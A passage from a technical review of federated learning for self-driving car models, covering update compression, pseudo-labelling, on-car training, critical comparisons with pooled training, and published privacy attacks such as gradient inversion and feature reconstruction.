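The simplest way to shrink the updates is to train only part of the model. Sun and colleagues keep the early and middle layers fixed, send them to each car once, and then exchange only the last layers, which turn features into bounding boxes and labels. This reduces the update from 45.2 to 14.5 million weights, which cuts the transfer time from 72 to 23 seconds at 32 bits per weight and 20 Mbit/s. However, their own method uses several alternative versions of the last layers to compensate for the fixed ones. With three versions, the update grows to 46.4 million weights, slightly more than for the full model.

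Large models allow a much bigger reduction through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The car leaves a large table of weights W as it is and learns a correction that is the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. Xiang and colleagues, who use LoRA in *FLAD*, put the usual share at 0.1 to 1 per cent. An update for the model with 10 billion weights would then be 20 to 200 MB and take 8 to 80 seconds to send.

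Averaging the two tables in these add-ons, B and A, separately can introduce an error, because the correction each car learns is their product. Suppose one car returns B = 1 and A = 1, and another returns B = −1 and A = −1. Both have learned the same correction, 1, but the tables average to 0 and 0, so the correction vanishes. Real cars start from the same values and rarely end up so far apart, but some error remains unless the server averages the products or keeps one of the tables fixed.

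Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. At 8 bits instead of 32, the 273 MB update shrinks to 68 MB and takes 27 seconds to send. The car loses less precision if it sends the change in each weight instead of the weight itself, because the changes cover a narrower range. If the changes all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the 256 values that 8 bits allow are less than 0.001 apart. Averaging over many cars cancels part of the rounding error.

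Chellapandi and colleagues describe a distillation proposal in which cars send a server their models' outputs, such as bounding boxes, instead of weights. The server averages the outputs and sends them back, and each car trains its model to reproduce the average. If a car sends 20 boxes for each of 1,000 images, and each box takes 24 bytes, the message is only 480 KB. The cars could also use different models. But the server can only average boxes that refer to the same scene, so all the cars would need a common set of images, and their outputs would convey only what their models had learned that is relevant to those images. If none of the images shows snow, a car that has trained on snowy roads has little chance of improving how the other cars' models handle them.

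### A large driving model across car, edge and cloud

*FLAD* combines several of these methods. Its driving system consists mainly of a vision encoder, which turns camera and lidar data into features, and a language model, which uses the features to choose a path. The cars train the encoder by federated averaging, first at edge servers and then in the cloud. They never train or upload the language model. The cloud distils a driving version of it from a general language model, using public driving data. The cars keep their recordings but send features to their local edge server, which uses them to adapt the driving version to its area with LoRA and distils it from 7 billion weights to 3 billion.

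Some cars lack the memory to train even the encoder, because training takes about ten times as much memory as the model itself. *FLAD* splits the encoder's layers among a group of such cars. The first car runs the first layers on its own images and sends the resulting features to the second car, which runs the next layers, and so on. The cars then pass corrections to the weights back along the chain. They take turns as the first car in the chain, because otherwise the model would learn only from one car's images. The server groups cars that it predicts will stay near each other and prepares plans in case one drops out.

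Xiang and colleagues tested the chain on small NVIDIA Jetson computers. Three of them together reached 75 per cent of the speed of a single machine with enough memory. After a failure, the group resumed training in 5 seconds, compared with 50 for a full restart. Xiang and colleagues say the heavy wireless traffic is still an unsolved problem. In a test with two devices, each handled about 2.4 GB in less than 15 minutes, a steady 22 Mbit/s, which is more than the whole 20 Mbit/s uplink in the calculations above.

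Xiang and colleagues tested the driving in a simulator, with data spread over 50 virtual cars, five of which trained in each round. Traffic light recognition improved from 79.9 to 92.7 per cent. The encoder had already been trained centrally, and the federated stage trained it further on data from particular towns, so the improvement may come from the extra local data as much as from the method. The driving results are hard to interpret. With its best language model, the system completed 30.8 per cent of the route on average and had an infraction score of 0.38, where 1 would normally mean no infractions. They define the driving score as the product of these two figures, which would be about 12, but they report 30.

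### Training without labels

The simulator used in *FLAD* automatically labels each image with the colour of every traffic light and the position of every pedestrian. *Sense4FL* uses a public dataset that people have already labelled. A customer's car has plenty of recordings but nobody to label them, and sending them to a labelling company would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

A car can record its own path, so the driver's actions can supply the right answers for training. Viala Bellander and Ghafir trained a model to predict this path from a single picture, using pictures from Zenseact's test cars and the paths the cars then followed. They described each path by 17 points between 5 and 165 metres ahead, measured by satellite positioning and motion sensors. About two-thirds of the usable pictures showed the car going straight on, so they kept equal numbers of left turns, right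 turns and straight stretches; otherwise, the model could have scored well by always predicting a straight line. With only 327 pictures for each of five simulated clients, federated training gave an average error of 1.95 metres, compared with 2.54 metres when each client trained alone.

The path a driver takes is an ambiguous label at a junction, because the picture doesn't show whether the driver intended to go left, right or straight on. The path also doesn't record the reason for a manoeuvre. When a driver swings out around a parked van, the label is a curve that doesn't mark the van or the cyclist beside it. Driver actions can therefore help to train a planner, but they are a poor way to teach a detector what a cyclist looks like.

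A detector needs labelled objects to train on, and a larger model, called the teacher, can supply the labels. Labels that a model produces for another model, or for itself, are called pseudo-labels. The teacher doesn't have to be fast, because it can run while the car is parked. A large vision-language model that takes 10 seconds per picture can label 2,880 pictures in an eight-hour night.

Sun and colleagues combine pseudo-labels with a small set of human labels. In one of their simulations, the server has 2,000 labelled pictures from cloudy days, and the cars have 18,000 unlabelled ones from overcast, rainy and snowy days. In each round, the cars train on pseudo-labels, the server averages their updates, and the server then trains the averaged model on its labelled pictures. Training on the cars' pictures makes the model more general but less precise, and training on the server's has the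 opposite effect. To balance the two, the server also mixes a little of its previous model into each new average.

Viala Bellander and Ghafir filter the pseudo-labels by confidence. To learn which part of a picture is road, the car makes two altered copies of it, one slightly rotated or shifted, the other heavily blurred and falsely coloured. If the model is at least 99 per cent confident on average about the first copy, its prediction becomes the label for the second. This trains the model to make the same prediction under worse conditions. But the filter rejects pictures on which the model has low confidence, and a model trained on few snowy pictures will be least confident about snow.

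Pseudo-labels can also repeat the teacher's mistakes. If the small detector in *TURBO*'s street scene labelled the picture, it would leave out the pedestrian it had missed, and training on that label would teach the model to miss such pedestrians with more confidence. *CATCHFed* (2025) identifies this confirmation bias as one reason pseudo-labels work less well in federated training than in pooled training. A car's model trains on pseudo-labels alone until the server corrects it, while pooled training combines them with human labels.

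A larger teacher makes fewer mistakes, but they may all be biased in the same direction. *Cooperative Pseudo Labeling for Unsupervised Federated Classification* (2025) points out that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with words, favours certain categories even when they are wrong. In its proposed method, each client reports how many examples of each category it found, and the server then sets quotas so that no category dominates. *FedUDG* (2026) warns that even correct pseudo-labels may reinforce shortcuts that work in only one environment, such as recognising cyclists by the coloured lane they ride in, and that clients without labels can pass these shortcuts on to the shared model. Human labels on the server provide a common reference for finding such errors.

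The third substitute for human labels is **self-supervision**, in which the model learns from the recording alone. The car might hide part of a picture and train the model to fill it in, or train the model to produce similar features for two different crops of the same picture. This works with every recording and doesn't copy a teacher model's errors. The model learns to tell shapes and textures apart, but not which ones are pedestrians, so the server still needs labelled pictures to train the last layers. In 2023, Viala Bellander and Ghafir judged that such methods had not yet caught up with training on human labels. RISE, a Swedish research institute, is working with Zenseact and NVIDIA's federated learning team on a project that combines self-supervision with distillation.

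A fleet could train the early layers with self-supervision, the detector with a teacher model, and the planner on the paths drivers took. People would still need to label some pictures, particularly of the rare cases where the teacher is least reliable. Those pictures would most likely come from the developer's own test cars.

### When a car can train

Phones usually train models only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and an electric car parked at a home charger meets much the same conditions. On the road, training would compete with the driving software for memory, cooling and processor time. *Sense4FL* and *FLAD* both plan for cars to train while driving, which makes their deadlines much tighter than necessary.

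A car that trains while parked should also be plugged in. If training draws about a kilowatt, as the full computer did in Lin and colleagues' calculation, eight hours of training would use 8 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive a typical electric car almost 50 kilometres. With the car plugged in, the owner loses no range but pays for the electricity. A petrol car's 12-volt battery usually holds less than one kilowatt-hour and would be flat within an hour. Robotaxis charge at depots, where the company could copy the recordings over a cable and train on them in a data centre, so it has less reason to train in the car.

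Training on board vehicles is still at the research stage. *Federated Fleet Learning*, a page from Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, describes a project led by Zenseact and planned for January 2023 to June 2026, in which vehicles use their own computers to train models on data they have collected. According to AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*, the project uses Zenseact's and Volvo Cars' development fleet, which is a much easier setting than customers' cars.

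Training at night also means the car has to keep the day's recordings until then. Vinnova's *Continuous, Active Federated Learning for Data Streams* notes that storing such data can create privacy and security risks. It describes a second project, running until May 2027, which aims to train on camera data as it arrives. The car would then not need to keep the recordings for training, but the training would have to share the computer with the driving software.

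## Comparing federated training with pooled training

Federated training lets a developer train a model without pooling the recordings, but the model may be less accurate than one trained on the same recordings in one place. Published results range from a clear loss of accuracy to an apparent gain, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

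Federated and pooled training should use the same recordings, labels and network. Researchers should tune each method with equal effort, for example by trying the same number of step sizes, and test both models on pictures that neither was trained on. They should also repeat each run, because a difference of half a point can be due to chance.

The amount of training is harder to equalise. An epoch is one pass over the data, in which the model trains once on every picture. Suppose there are 32,000 pictures and the model adjusts its weights after every 32. Pooled training then makes 1,000 adjustments per pass, each building on the one before. If eight clients hold 4,000 pictures each, every client makes only 125. Equal passes take about the same amount of computing, but the pooled model goes through eight times as many successive adjustments. One solution is to train each model until its score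 on a separate set of pictures stops improving, and to report how many passes that took.

A comparison of federated and pooled training needs separate scores for rare conditions. If 5 per cent of the test pictures show snow and a model scores 20 points lower on them, its average over all pictures falls by only one point.

The thesis by Viala Bellander and Ghafir compares federated and pooled training with a third useful case, a client training alone. In its path-prediction test, the average error was 1.95 metres for federated training, 2.12 for pooled training and 2.54 for a client alone. The federated model's lead over the pooled one is doubtful, because the thesis used a single random sample of images and took each model's lowest error at any point in training. The clients also held equal random shares of the data, so the test did not cover uneven data.

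Their test of finding the road in a picture is more informative. Using the same 100 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled pictures, pooled training had an error of 0.151 and federated training had an error of 0.156, where 0 means a perfect match. Training on only the labelled pictures gave an error of 0.179, so federated training kept about four-fifths of the benefit of the unlabelled ones. Overall, they judged federated training equal to ordinary training or slightly worse.

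Some comparisons change the model as well as the training method. In *Federated Learning-based Semantic Segmentation for Lane and Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Alshammari, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pooled data to label every pixel of a street scene, and it reached 92.5 per cent accuracy. The network they trained across ten simulated clients has three small image layers and, according to its list of layers, gives one label per picture, so its 88.7 per cent accuracy is for a different task. They also added noise to this second network's updates for privacy. They report that its accuracy rose from 81.5 to 88.7 per cent when they raised the number of rounds from 20 to 70, but they also raised the number of training passes each client made per round from 5 to 20.

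### Object detection with simulated cars

Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, measured accuracy, memory and power together. They divided three public datasets of labelled street images among simulated cars, with four cars each for KITTI and nuScenes and eight for the more varied BDD100K. The cars trained one after another on a single H100 data-centre GPU. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv8, the most accurate of the three YOLO detectors tested.

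| Dataset | Pooled | Federated, server waits for every client | Federated, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 81.6 | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| BDD100K | 61.4 | 61.5 | 45.7 |
| nuScenes | 56.3 | 60.6 | 41.8 |

When the server waits for every client, federated training appears to match or beat pooled training on all three datasets. But the pooled model trained for only 10 passes over the data, while the federated model trained for 10 rounds of 3 passes each, or 30 in total. The extra training could explain the whole advantage. The advantage is largest on KITTI and almost disappears on BDD100K, which has the most images, so 10 passes over it already include many updates to the model.

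Scores from individual rounds support this explanation. In a KITTI test with missing clients, one federated run reached 81.0 per cent after three rounds, or 9 passes, and 83.3 per cent after four rounds, or 12 passes. The pooled model scored between the two, with 81.6 per cent after 10 passes. The federated run finished at 87.3 per cent, so it probably used YOLOv8 as well.

The same problem affects their test of Deformable DETR, a slower detector of a different type. It scored 58.0 per cent on BDD100K after 90 passes of federated training and 53.6 per cent after 50 passes of pooled training.

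The clients also had similar mixes of objects and differed mainly in how many they had, although Cherukuri and colleagues describe the mixes as different. On BDD100K, the largest client has 66 times as many labelled cars as the smallest, but every client has 12 or 13 pedestrians per 100 cars. Client drift should be mild with such similar data. That may be why FedProx, the variant designed to limit drift, improved accuracy by at most half a point in the main comparison. FedProx also made training 15 to 18 per cent slower.

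Asynchronous training did badly on the two more varied datasets. Cherukuri and colleagues attribute this to the faster clients, whose data came to dominate the shared model. But they also limited the method to ten updates. If that means ten client updates in total, the eight BDD100K clients averaged just over one each, compared with ten each when the server waited for every client. The drop to 45.7 per cent may therefore reflect too little training as much as the asynchronous method.

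A test with 60 clients resembled a fleet more closely. With KITTI divided evenly among them, accuracy was 69.7 per cent, well below the 83 to 88 per cent that the YOLO models reached with four clients. Giving each client five times as many pictures, most of them shared with other clients, raised accuracy to 88.1 per cent. Cherukuri and colleagues conclude that each client needs plenty of data, but the clients also did five times as much training per round, and real cars would not hold copies of each other's pictures. The 69.7 per cent result is more relevant to carmakers, since each car may have only a few labelled pictures.

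### Missing clients, darkness and snow

On BDD100K, accuracy stayed between 58.6 and 60.7 per cent when any one client was missing. With two missing, it ranged from 59.1 per cent without the two smallest clients to 47.8 per cent without the two largest, which hold three-quarters of the labelled cars.

The amount of missing data does not fully explain these scores. The model scored 58.6 per cent without the largest client, which has half the labelled cars, but only 52.8 per cent without the third and fourth largest, which together have less than a fifth. Cherukuri and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

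Differences in computing power also affect accuracy. When the two largest BDD100K clients trained on images of 960 by 960 pixels and the rest on 640 by 640, accuracy was 66.3 per cent. It fell to 57.4 per cent when those two used 320 by 320. If the most-driven cars in a fleet have the oldest computers, the shared model could therefore be less accurate for every car.

Lighting had a larger effect than most of these changes. YOLOv8 scored 62.5 per cent by day and 51.3 per cent at night when trained only on daytime pictures. When trained only on night pictures, it scored 48.6 per cent by day and 54.2 per cent at night.

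Snow was the hardest weather for a shared model. YOLOv8 scored 57.9 per cent on snowy pictures when trained on all kinds of weather, compared with 63.6 per cent when trained on snow alone. In rain, both approaches scored about 59 per cent. BDD100K has slightly fewer rainy pictures than snowy ones, so rarity alone can't explain the loss in snow.

These lighting and weather results don't include scores for a pooled model. The score of a pooled detector trained on all weather might drop just as much in snow, so the results show how much conditions matter but not whether federated training makes the problem worse.

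### Memory, power and vehicle hardware

Training needs a lot of memory because the computer must keep the results of each layer until it has calculated the corrections to the weights. In tests by Cherukuri and colleagues, the YOLO detectors needed between 7.5 and 66 GB, depending on the model, the image size and the batch size (the number of images the GPU processes together). Deformable DETR needed up to 93 GB.

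For a car with little memory, reducing the batch size would work better than reducing the image size. With 320 by 320 pixel images in batches of 32, YOLOv8 used 7.5 GB of memory and scored 41.2 per cent on BDD100K. With 960 by 960 pixel images in batches of four, it used 8.1 GB and scored 62.9 per cent. Training took about five times as long with the larger images, but that matters little for a car parked overnight.

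Power was a smaller problem than memory in these tests. The GPU drew 250 to 375 watts during training. For the client with the most data, ten rounds of YOLOv8 with medium-sized pictures took 936 seconds and used less than 0.1 kilowatt-hours. A car's chip would take longer but draw less power, and a real fleet would probably need many more rounds. Even so, memory is likely to limit training in the car before energy does.

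Tests on small computers support this. In *iFLOW*, Wang, Yao and colleagues used three 16 GB NVIDIA Orin NX boards connected by Wi-Fi. Each board trained three models in turn, to find lanes, detect objects and predict the driver's next manoeuvre. One pass took about 20 to 78 seconds, and memory use on one board stayed around 85 per cent. Larger car computers have more memory, but these test-bench boards did not have to share theirs with a full driving system.

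Wang and colleagues say that their system outperforms centralised training, but their experiments compare it only with two other ways of scheduling federated training. They measured error during training instead of accuracy on new pictures. They also gave every board the same data for each model, so the test can't show whether one car benefits from what another has seen.

The system finished training sooner than the other two schedulers. On one board, it took 1,043 seconds, compared with 1,764 and 1,900. A large language model on a separate workstation chose which model each board trained next, but training was faster because the boards didn't wait for each other. Under the other schedulers, the same board was idle for 760 and 876 seconds. Without that idle time, all three methods would have taken between 1,000 and 1,050 seconds.

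### From detecting objects to driving

A higher detection score does not guarantee better driving. Steering scores in many federated studies have a similar limitation, because these studies test the model on recordings, where its mistakes never build up. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what happens next.

Lian and López (2026), in *FedE2E*, compared federated with pooled training in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a compact end-to-end model that turns camera images, speed and a navigation command into steering and acceleration, using recordings from four simulated towns with between 72,000 and 126,000 samples each. Each client represents an organisation with recordings from one town. The driving score, measured over 220 test routes, combines how much of each route the car completes with penalties for infractions.

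| Training | Driving score | Routes driven successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Best single client | 50.0 | 18.8% |
| Plain averaging, one round | 7.1 | 0% |
| Plain averaging, five rounds | 58.5 | 25.0% |
| *FedE2E*, one round | 55.9 | 24.7% |
| *FedE2E*, five rounds | 60.4 | 27.0% |
| Pooled | 63.3 | 29.2% |

The score of 7.1 is an extreme example of client drift. Each client trained its model for 80 passes over its own town's data before the server averaged the models. The car driven by the averaged model completed an average of only about 8 per cent of each route. Its infraction rating was the best of all, at 0.93 out of 1, because it drove too little to break many rules.

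In the first round, *FedE2E* trains a shared model from the clients' models instead of averaging them. The clients send their trained models to the server, which has its own labelled recordings from one of the towns. The server runs these recordings through each client's model and adjusts the statistics that the model uses to scale its features, so that they suit the new pictures. It also rotates the separately trained models' features into a common coordinate system to make them compatible. It then blends the features, giving more weight to models that agree with the others, and trains the shared model to reproduce both the blend and the recorded driving. The rotation helped most, and leaving it out lowered the score by 5 points.

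From the second round onwards, the clients use plain averaging. After five rounds, *FedE2E* closed 78 per cent of the gap between the best single client and pooled training, while plain averaging alone closed 64 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from repeated rounds, although *FedE2E* would suit organisations willing to share a model only once.

The FedProx results show why tuning matters in such comparisons. FedProx scored 26.3 after one round, far better than plain averaging, but only 26.9 after five, when plain averaging had reached 58.5. FedProx penalizes clients for moving away from the shared model, which probably held them back once that model was good. A weaker penalty might have changed the ranking.

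Lian and López also scored different driving skills separately. The pooled model handled 33.3 per cent of emergency-braking scenarios correctly, compared with 28.3 per cent for *FedE2E* after one round and 21.1 per cent for the best single client. *FedE2E* did better than the pooled model at giving way, with 46.7 per cent against 36.7, but its results varied by 17 points between runs. Even the pooled model failed on more than two-thirds of the routes, so the 3-point difference in driving score can't be used to predict how much federated training would reduce performance in a system good enough for public roads.

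There is less evidence for larger models. Li, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Co-VLA*, trained vision-language-action models on data from separate robots and report performance comparable to centralised training, whether they trained the whole model or only small add-ons. However, robots handling objects are a different problem from cars in traffic. Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks*, tried federated training of a large model on Waymo's public dataset, but describe the use of such models in vehicle networks as largely unexplored.

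### NVIDIA's models in production

NVIDIA has used its cross-border system to train and release about a dozen driving models. Some detect traffic lights and signs, some predict where other vehicles will go, and one recognises whether a vehicle's door is open. The number of data scientists using the system grew from two to about 30 in a year, which is good evidence that the system is practical for regular development work.

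The system's two clients take turns training the model. One trains it on its own recordings, and the server passes the new weights to the other, which continues from there. NVIDIA chose this arrangement to keep the clients' updates from conflicting. The updates aren't averaged, so one can't dilute the other, but the order of training may matter. In the earlier example of a dry-road car and a snow car, suppose each trains until its own error is as low as possible. The weight ends at 1 if the snow car trains last and at 0 if the dry-road car does. Shorter turns reduce this effect but require more transfers between countries.

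According to NVIDIA, most of its federated models are as good as locally trained ones or better. In one example, the local model in the United States recognised a road sign only as a whole, while the federated model also identified the two labels on it, 80 and 12. NVIDIA gives no accuracy scores, but a single model that only matched the local ones would still be useful, because the company could seek approval for one model instead of one per country. NVIDIA also expects the extra data to help mainly with rare situations, which overall scores may not reflect.

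The baseline here is a model trained on one country's data, so the comparison measures the benefit of adding another country's recordings. It doesn't measure how much accuracy NVIDIA loses by not pooling them. Export restrictions make a pooled model hard to train, but NVIDIA could estimate the loss within one country. It could split that country's recordings between two simulated clients, then compare a federated model trained across them with a model trained on all the recordings together.

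NVIDIA's results are also of little use for judging how training would work in cars, because the training takes place in data centres, after the recordings have left the vehicles. It doesn't have to fit into a car's spare memory or wait for a good connection.

### From development cars to customers' cars

No carmaker appears to have reported federated training of a driving model on its customers' cars. Vinnova is funding the Swedish project on federated training in Zenseact's and Volvo Cars' development cars with about SEK 5.5 million. Viala Bellander and Ghafir say that their thesis partly inspired the project. The partners want to find out when a model trained this way meets their requirements, and how much computing and storage the next generation of cars would need. In March 2026, Vinnova still listed the project as ongoing and gave no accuracy results.

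Vinnova's *FREEPORT* describes a project in which Volvo's truck business installed data collection systems on test and customer vehicles. The project, completed in August 2025, demonstrated live monitoring of energy use in a mine and of slippery roads, which are simpler tasks than driving. The slippery-road demonstration ran on ten small computers at an event in Gothenburg. The project also worked on federated learning, but its reported results don't include a driving model trained on customers' vehicles.

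RISE's project with Zenseact and NVIDIA runs until June 2027 and, according to Vinnova's *DART2*, will evaluate NVIDIA's software for training across vehicle fleets.

RISE's *DREAM*, a larger project with a budget of SEK 15.8 million, could supply the data for a fair comparison. It plans to record a dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles and eventually make it public. If each recording is labelled with the vehicle that made it, researchers could treat every vehicle as a client and train the same network on the same recordings with both federated and pooled training. The data would then differ between clients as it does between real cars, and researchers could measure how well both models perform in snow and in darkness separately.

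## Limiting what updates and features reveal

Federated training keeps recordings in the car, and this privacy is the main reason to accept its slightly lower accuracy. But the car computes its updates and features from those recordings, and someone who obtains the updates or features can sometimes reconstruct the images.

### Who could look, and for what

The server operator is in the best position to learn about private data from the updates, since it receives each car's update separately unless the system prevents this. Security researchers call an operator honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol but analyses what it receives, and malicious if it also alters the model it sends out. A carmaker that runs its own server usually writes the cars' software too, so if it wanted the recordings, it could program the cars to upload them. The more realistic worry is a hacked server or one run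 by an outside company.

Parties other than the server operator see less. An eavesdropper can collect updates and features in transit if the connection is unencrypted. Another client receives the shared model every round and can compare successive versions. Anyone who extracts the finished model from a car can study it for as long as they like. When cars share features with each other, every nearby vehicle and roadside unit in the system receives them.

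The survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that a vehicle's images may include faces and number plates. Most of the people recorded this way never agreed to take part. Dated recordings also show where the car went. Even without images, knowing that a car supplied data from a certain town in a certain week could reveal a journey.

### Why an update contains traces of the pictures

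*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the simplest case of recovering an image from a model update. The first layer of the network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. When the network trains on an image, the change in each weight equals the pixel's brightness times the change in the bias. Dividing the weight's change by the bias's change therefore gives the pixel's brightness.

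For example, if a picture has two pixels of brightness 0.2 and 0.9 and the factor is 0.5, the weight changes are 0.1 and 0.45 and the bias change is 0.5. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives back 0.2 and 0.9. If a second picture with pixels of 0.8 and 0.1 contributes with the same factor, the weight changes add up to 0.5 and 0.5, and the bias changes to 1.0. Division then gives 0.5 and 0.5, the average of the two pictures.

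Most image networks start with a different kind of layer, for which this division doesn't work. The attacker has to search instead. Starting from random noise, the attacker calculates the update that this guess would produce, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference:

minimise D(∇ℓ(x), g) + λR(x)

Here x is the guess, ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient it produces, g is the gradient from the car, and D measures the mismatch between the two gradients. R penalises speckle that real photographs don't have, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers call this attack gradient inversion. In their tests, Guo and colleagues adjusted the guess 24,000 times per attack.

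### From the 2019 attack to realistic training

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 paper's public code attacked simple networks such as LeNet, a design from the 1990s. A 2020 successor could recover one high-resolution picture or up to 100 small ones, according to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021). However, *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports that both attacks get worse with batches of more than eight pictures, and that a 2021 method reached batches of 48.

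More recent evaluations suggest that ordinary training is much harder to attack. Guo and colleagues found that the attack did worse with larger batches, larger pictures, deeper networks and models that had already been trained. A single picture was harder to recover from ResNet-50, a common image network, than 64 pictures from the smaller ResNet-18. They also derived a limit on the total error that grows with the square root of the number of pixels in the batch. This proves little by itself, because quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the total error even if the error in each pixel stays the same.

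A car normally adjusts its model many times before uploading, and the server sees only the combined change. Guo and colleagues tested how well an attacker could reconstruct pictures from that change, using pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, five passes over the data and batches of 16. Their scores correspond to a typical pixel error of 18 per cent of the brightness range if the attacker imitated the car's training with the correct settings, 24 per cent with the wrong settings, and 28 per cent if the attacker treated the whole update as a single step. A plain grey picture would have an error of about 25 per cent. A carmaker that runs the server knows the settings, so the 18 per cent figure is more relevant.

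Valadi and colleagues ran what they believe is the first test of the attack on object detectors. They made the attack easier by using a single picture and a single training step, and by supplying the correct labels. Even so, the attack on YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR produced only noise or vague colour. The search seems to fail because it has no reliable signal pointing towards the true picture. In 88 to 97 per cent of comparisons, at least one of ten random changes to the guess improved the match more than a step towards the true picture did.

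The exception was YOLOv8-nano when the client trained it in inference mode, which let the attacker recover faint outlines. Batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread, explains the difference. In training mode, these statistics come from the current picture, which complicates the link between picture and gradient, whereas in inference mode they are fixed. Swin-T was the only image classifier tested at full resolution from which the attacker could partly recover the picture, and adding a second picture to the batch prevented this.

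These results are reassuring but narrow. Each setting had a single target picture, none of the pictures came from a car, and YOLOv8-nano had random starting weights. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. The tests also exclude attackers who use a second network that has already learned what realistic pictures look like. Valadi and colleagues cite one such attack, GradViT, which used statistics from a separately trained image network to guide its search and rebuilt pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

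A generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, may help an attacker exploit the small LoRA updates described earlier. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks such updates by searching over a generator's inputs, which are far fewer than the pixels. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA tests, the attack worked on small pictures and failed on large ones. They also found that one generator-based attack still produced realistic images of the right kind of object when they replaced the real gradient with random noise, because it already had the label, so a convincing picture can mislead.

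A malicious server can recover pictures much more effectively by adding a first layer of, say, 1,000 neurons, each of which responds only to pictures brighter than its own threshold. If only one picture in the batch has a brightness between two neighbouring thresholds, subtracting one neuron's changes from the other's isolates that picture, and the division described above recovers it exactly. In Guo and colleagues' test, this recovered 61 of the 64 full-size pictures in a batch.

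They consider the attack impractical because clients can detect the altered model. A car will detect it only if its software checks the model, for instance by accepting only designs on a signed list. A car that participates repeatedly also gives an attacker more material to work with. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that combine leaks from several rounds, and a car that trains every night may use similar pictures each time.

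### Rebuilding pictures from features

Features are easier to attack than updates because they describe one picture at a time. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) fed pictures through the first part of a network, collected the features and trained a second network to turn them back into pictures. The attacker doesn't need to know the first network's design. Someone who owned the same model of car might be able to use it to collect the pairs of pictures and features needed for training. The researchers used 4,096 pairs, and the attack still partly worked with 128.

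How much the attacker recovers depends on which layer the features come from. A standard classifier correctly named the main object in 71 per cent of pictures rebuilt from the first of ResNet-50's four main blocks of layers, 70 per cent from the third and 37 per cent from the fourth. For a layer deep inside YOLO11n, a small object detector, the figure was 24 per cent. Deeper features are therefore safer, but the car has to do more computation to produce them.

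Adding noise to the features and training the network to discard image detail lowered the figure only from 71 to 62 per cent. A method that suppresses selected features lowered it to 59 per cent. Compression doesn't solve the problem either. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, report that their reconstruction method also beats earlier ones on compressed and defended features. *Position Matters* (2026) warns that dropping or shuffling parts of the features may leave enough information to reconstruct the image.

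Perera and colleagues also stress that features don't determine every detail, so some details in a reconstruction are made up. A reconstructed image could show a sharp number plate with the wrong characters. An attacker might still learn that a red van stood outside a certain house. However, a recognition score for the main object doesn't measure how often faces or plates are reconstructed correctly.

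Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, used simulated driving data to test whether pictures could be rebuilt from the top-down features that cars share with each other. The rebuilt front-camera pictures showed the type and colour of vehicles, which the researchers say could help criminals track a police car. As a defence, they trained a small network to disguise the features while a second network tried to rebuild the pictures. With this defence, the car's score for mapping the street stayed at 57.3 per cent, and processing took 15 ms longer.

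The defence's benefit is hard to judge. The rebuilt pictures scored clearly worse on a measure of realism, but the typical pixel error rose only from about 21 to 23 per cent of the brightness range. The comparison also doesn't include a stronger attacker who trains a new network against the finished defence. Lidar features carry less risk, since lidar doesn't record colour and a map with 40-centimetre squares is too coarse to show a face.

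Messages that share features also reveal the sender's location, so a receiver can learn it without reconstructing anything from the features. According to *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026), each message contains the features, the sender's position and heading, and the time of capture. The receiver needs all of these to align the sender's view with its own. Changing the sender's identifier regularly makes it harder to link messages into a route, but a receiver that stays close to the car can still track it.

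### Inferring routes and participation

Membership inference means determining whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes a common method. The attacker trains imitation models, knowing which pictures each was trained on, then uses their behaviour to train a classifier that distinguishes training pictures from new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (2020) extended this to object detectors by drawing the predicted boxes on a blank image and giving that image to the classifier. It names video for autonomous driving among the data at risk. It also mentions that the method could be useful for checking whether a developer trained on illegally collected pictures.

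A membership inference attacker must already have the picture, or one very like it, so learning that it was used in training may reveal little about a pedestrian. Source inference, which tries to identify the client that held a picture, is a greater threat to the car's owner. If a picture shows a recognisable clinic and the attacker links it to one car, the attacker knows that the car was there.

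An update may also reveal general traits of the data. An update that mainly improves the recognition of trams, for example, suggests that the car has been in a city with trams. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (Islam and Zulkernine, 2025) includes this kind of attack, called property inference, in its survey of threats to connected vehicles. A carmaker would need to measure these risks on its own fleet, because how much a model memorizes of a picture depends on how rare the picture is and how often the model trains on it.

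The training system may reveal location more directly. Route-based selection, as in *Sense4FL*, requires cars to report their position. Collecting updates at an edge server also reveals roughly where each car connected. Hiding the contents of the updates doesn't prevent either disclosure.

### Secure aggregation

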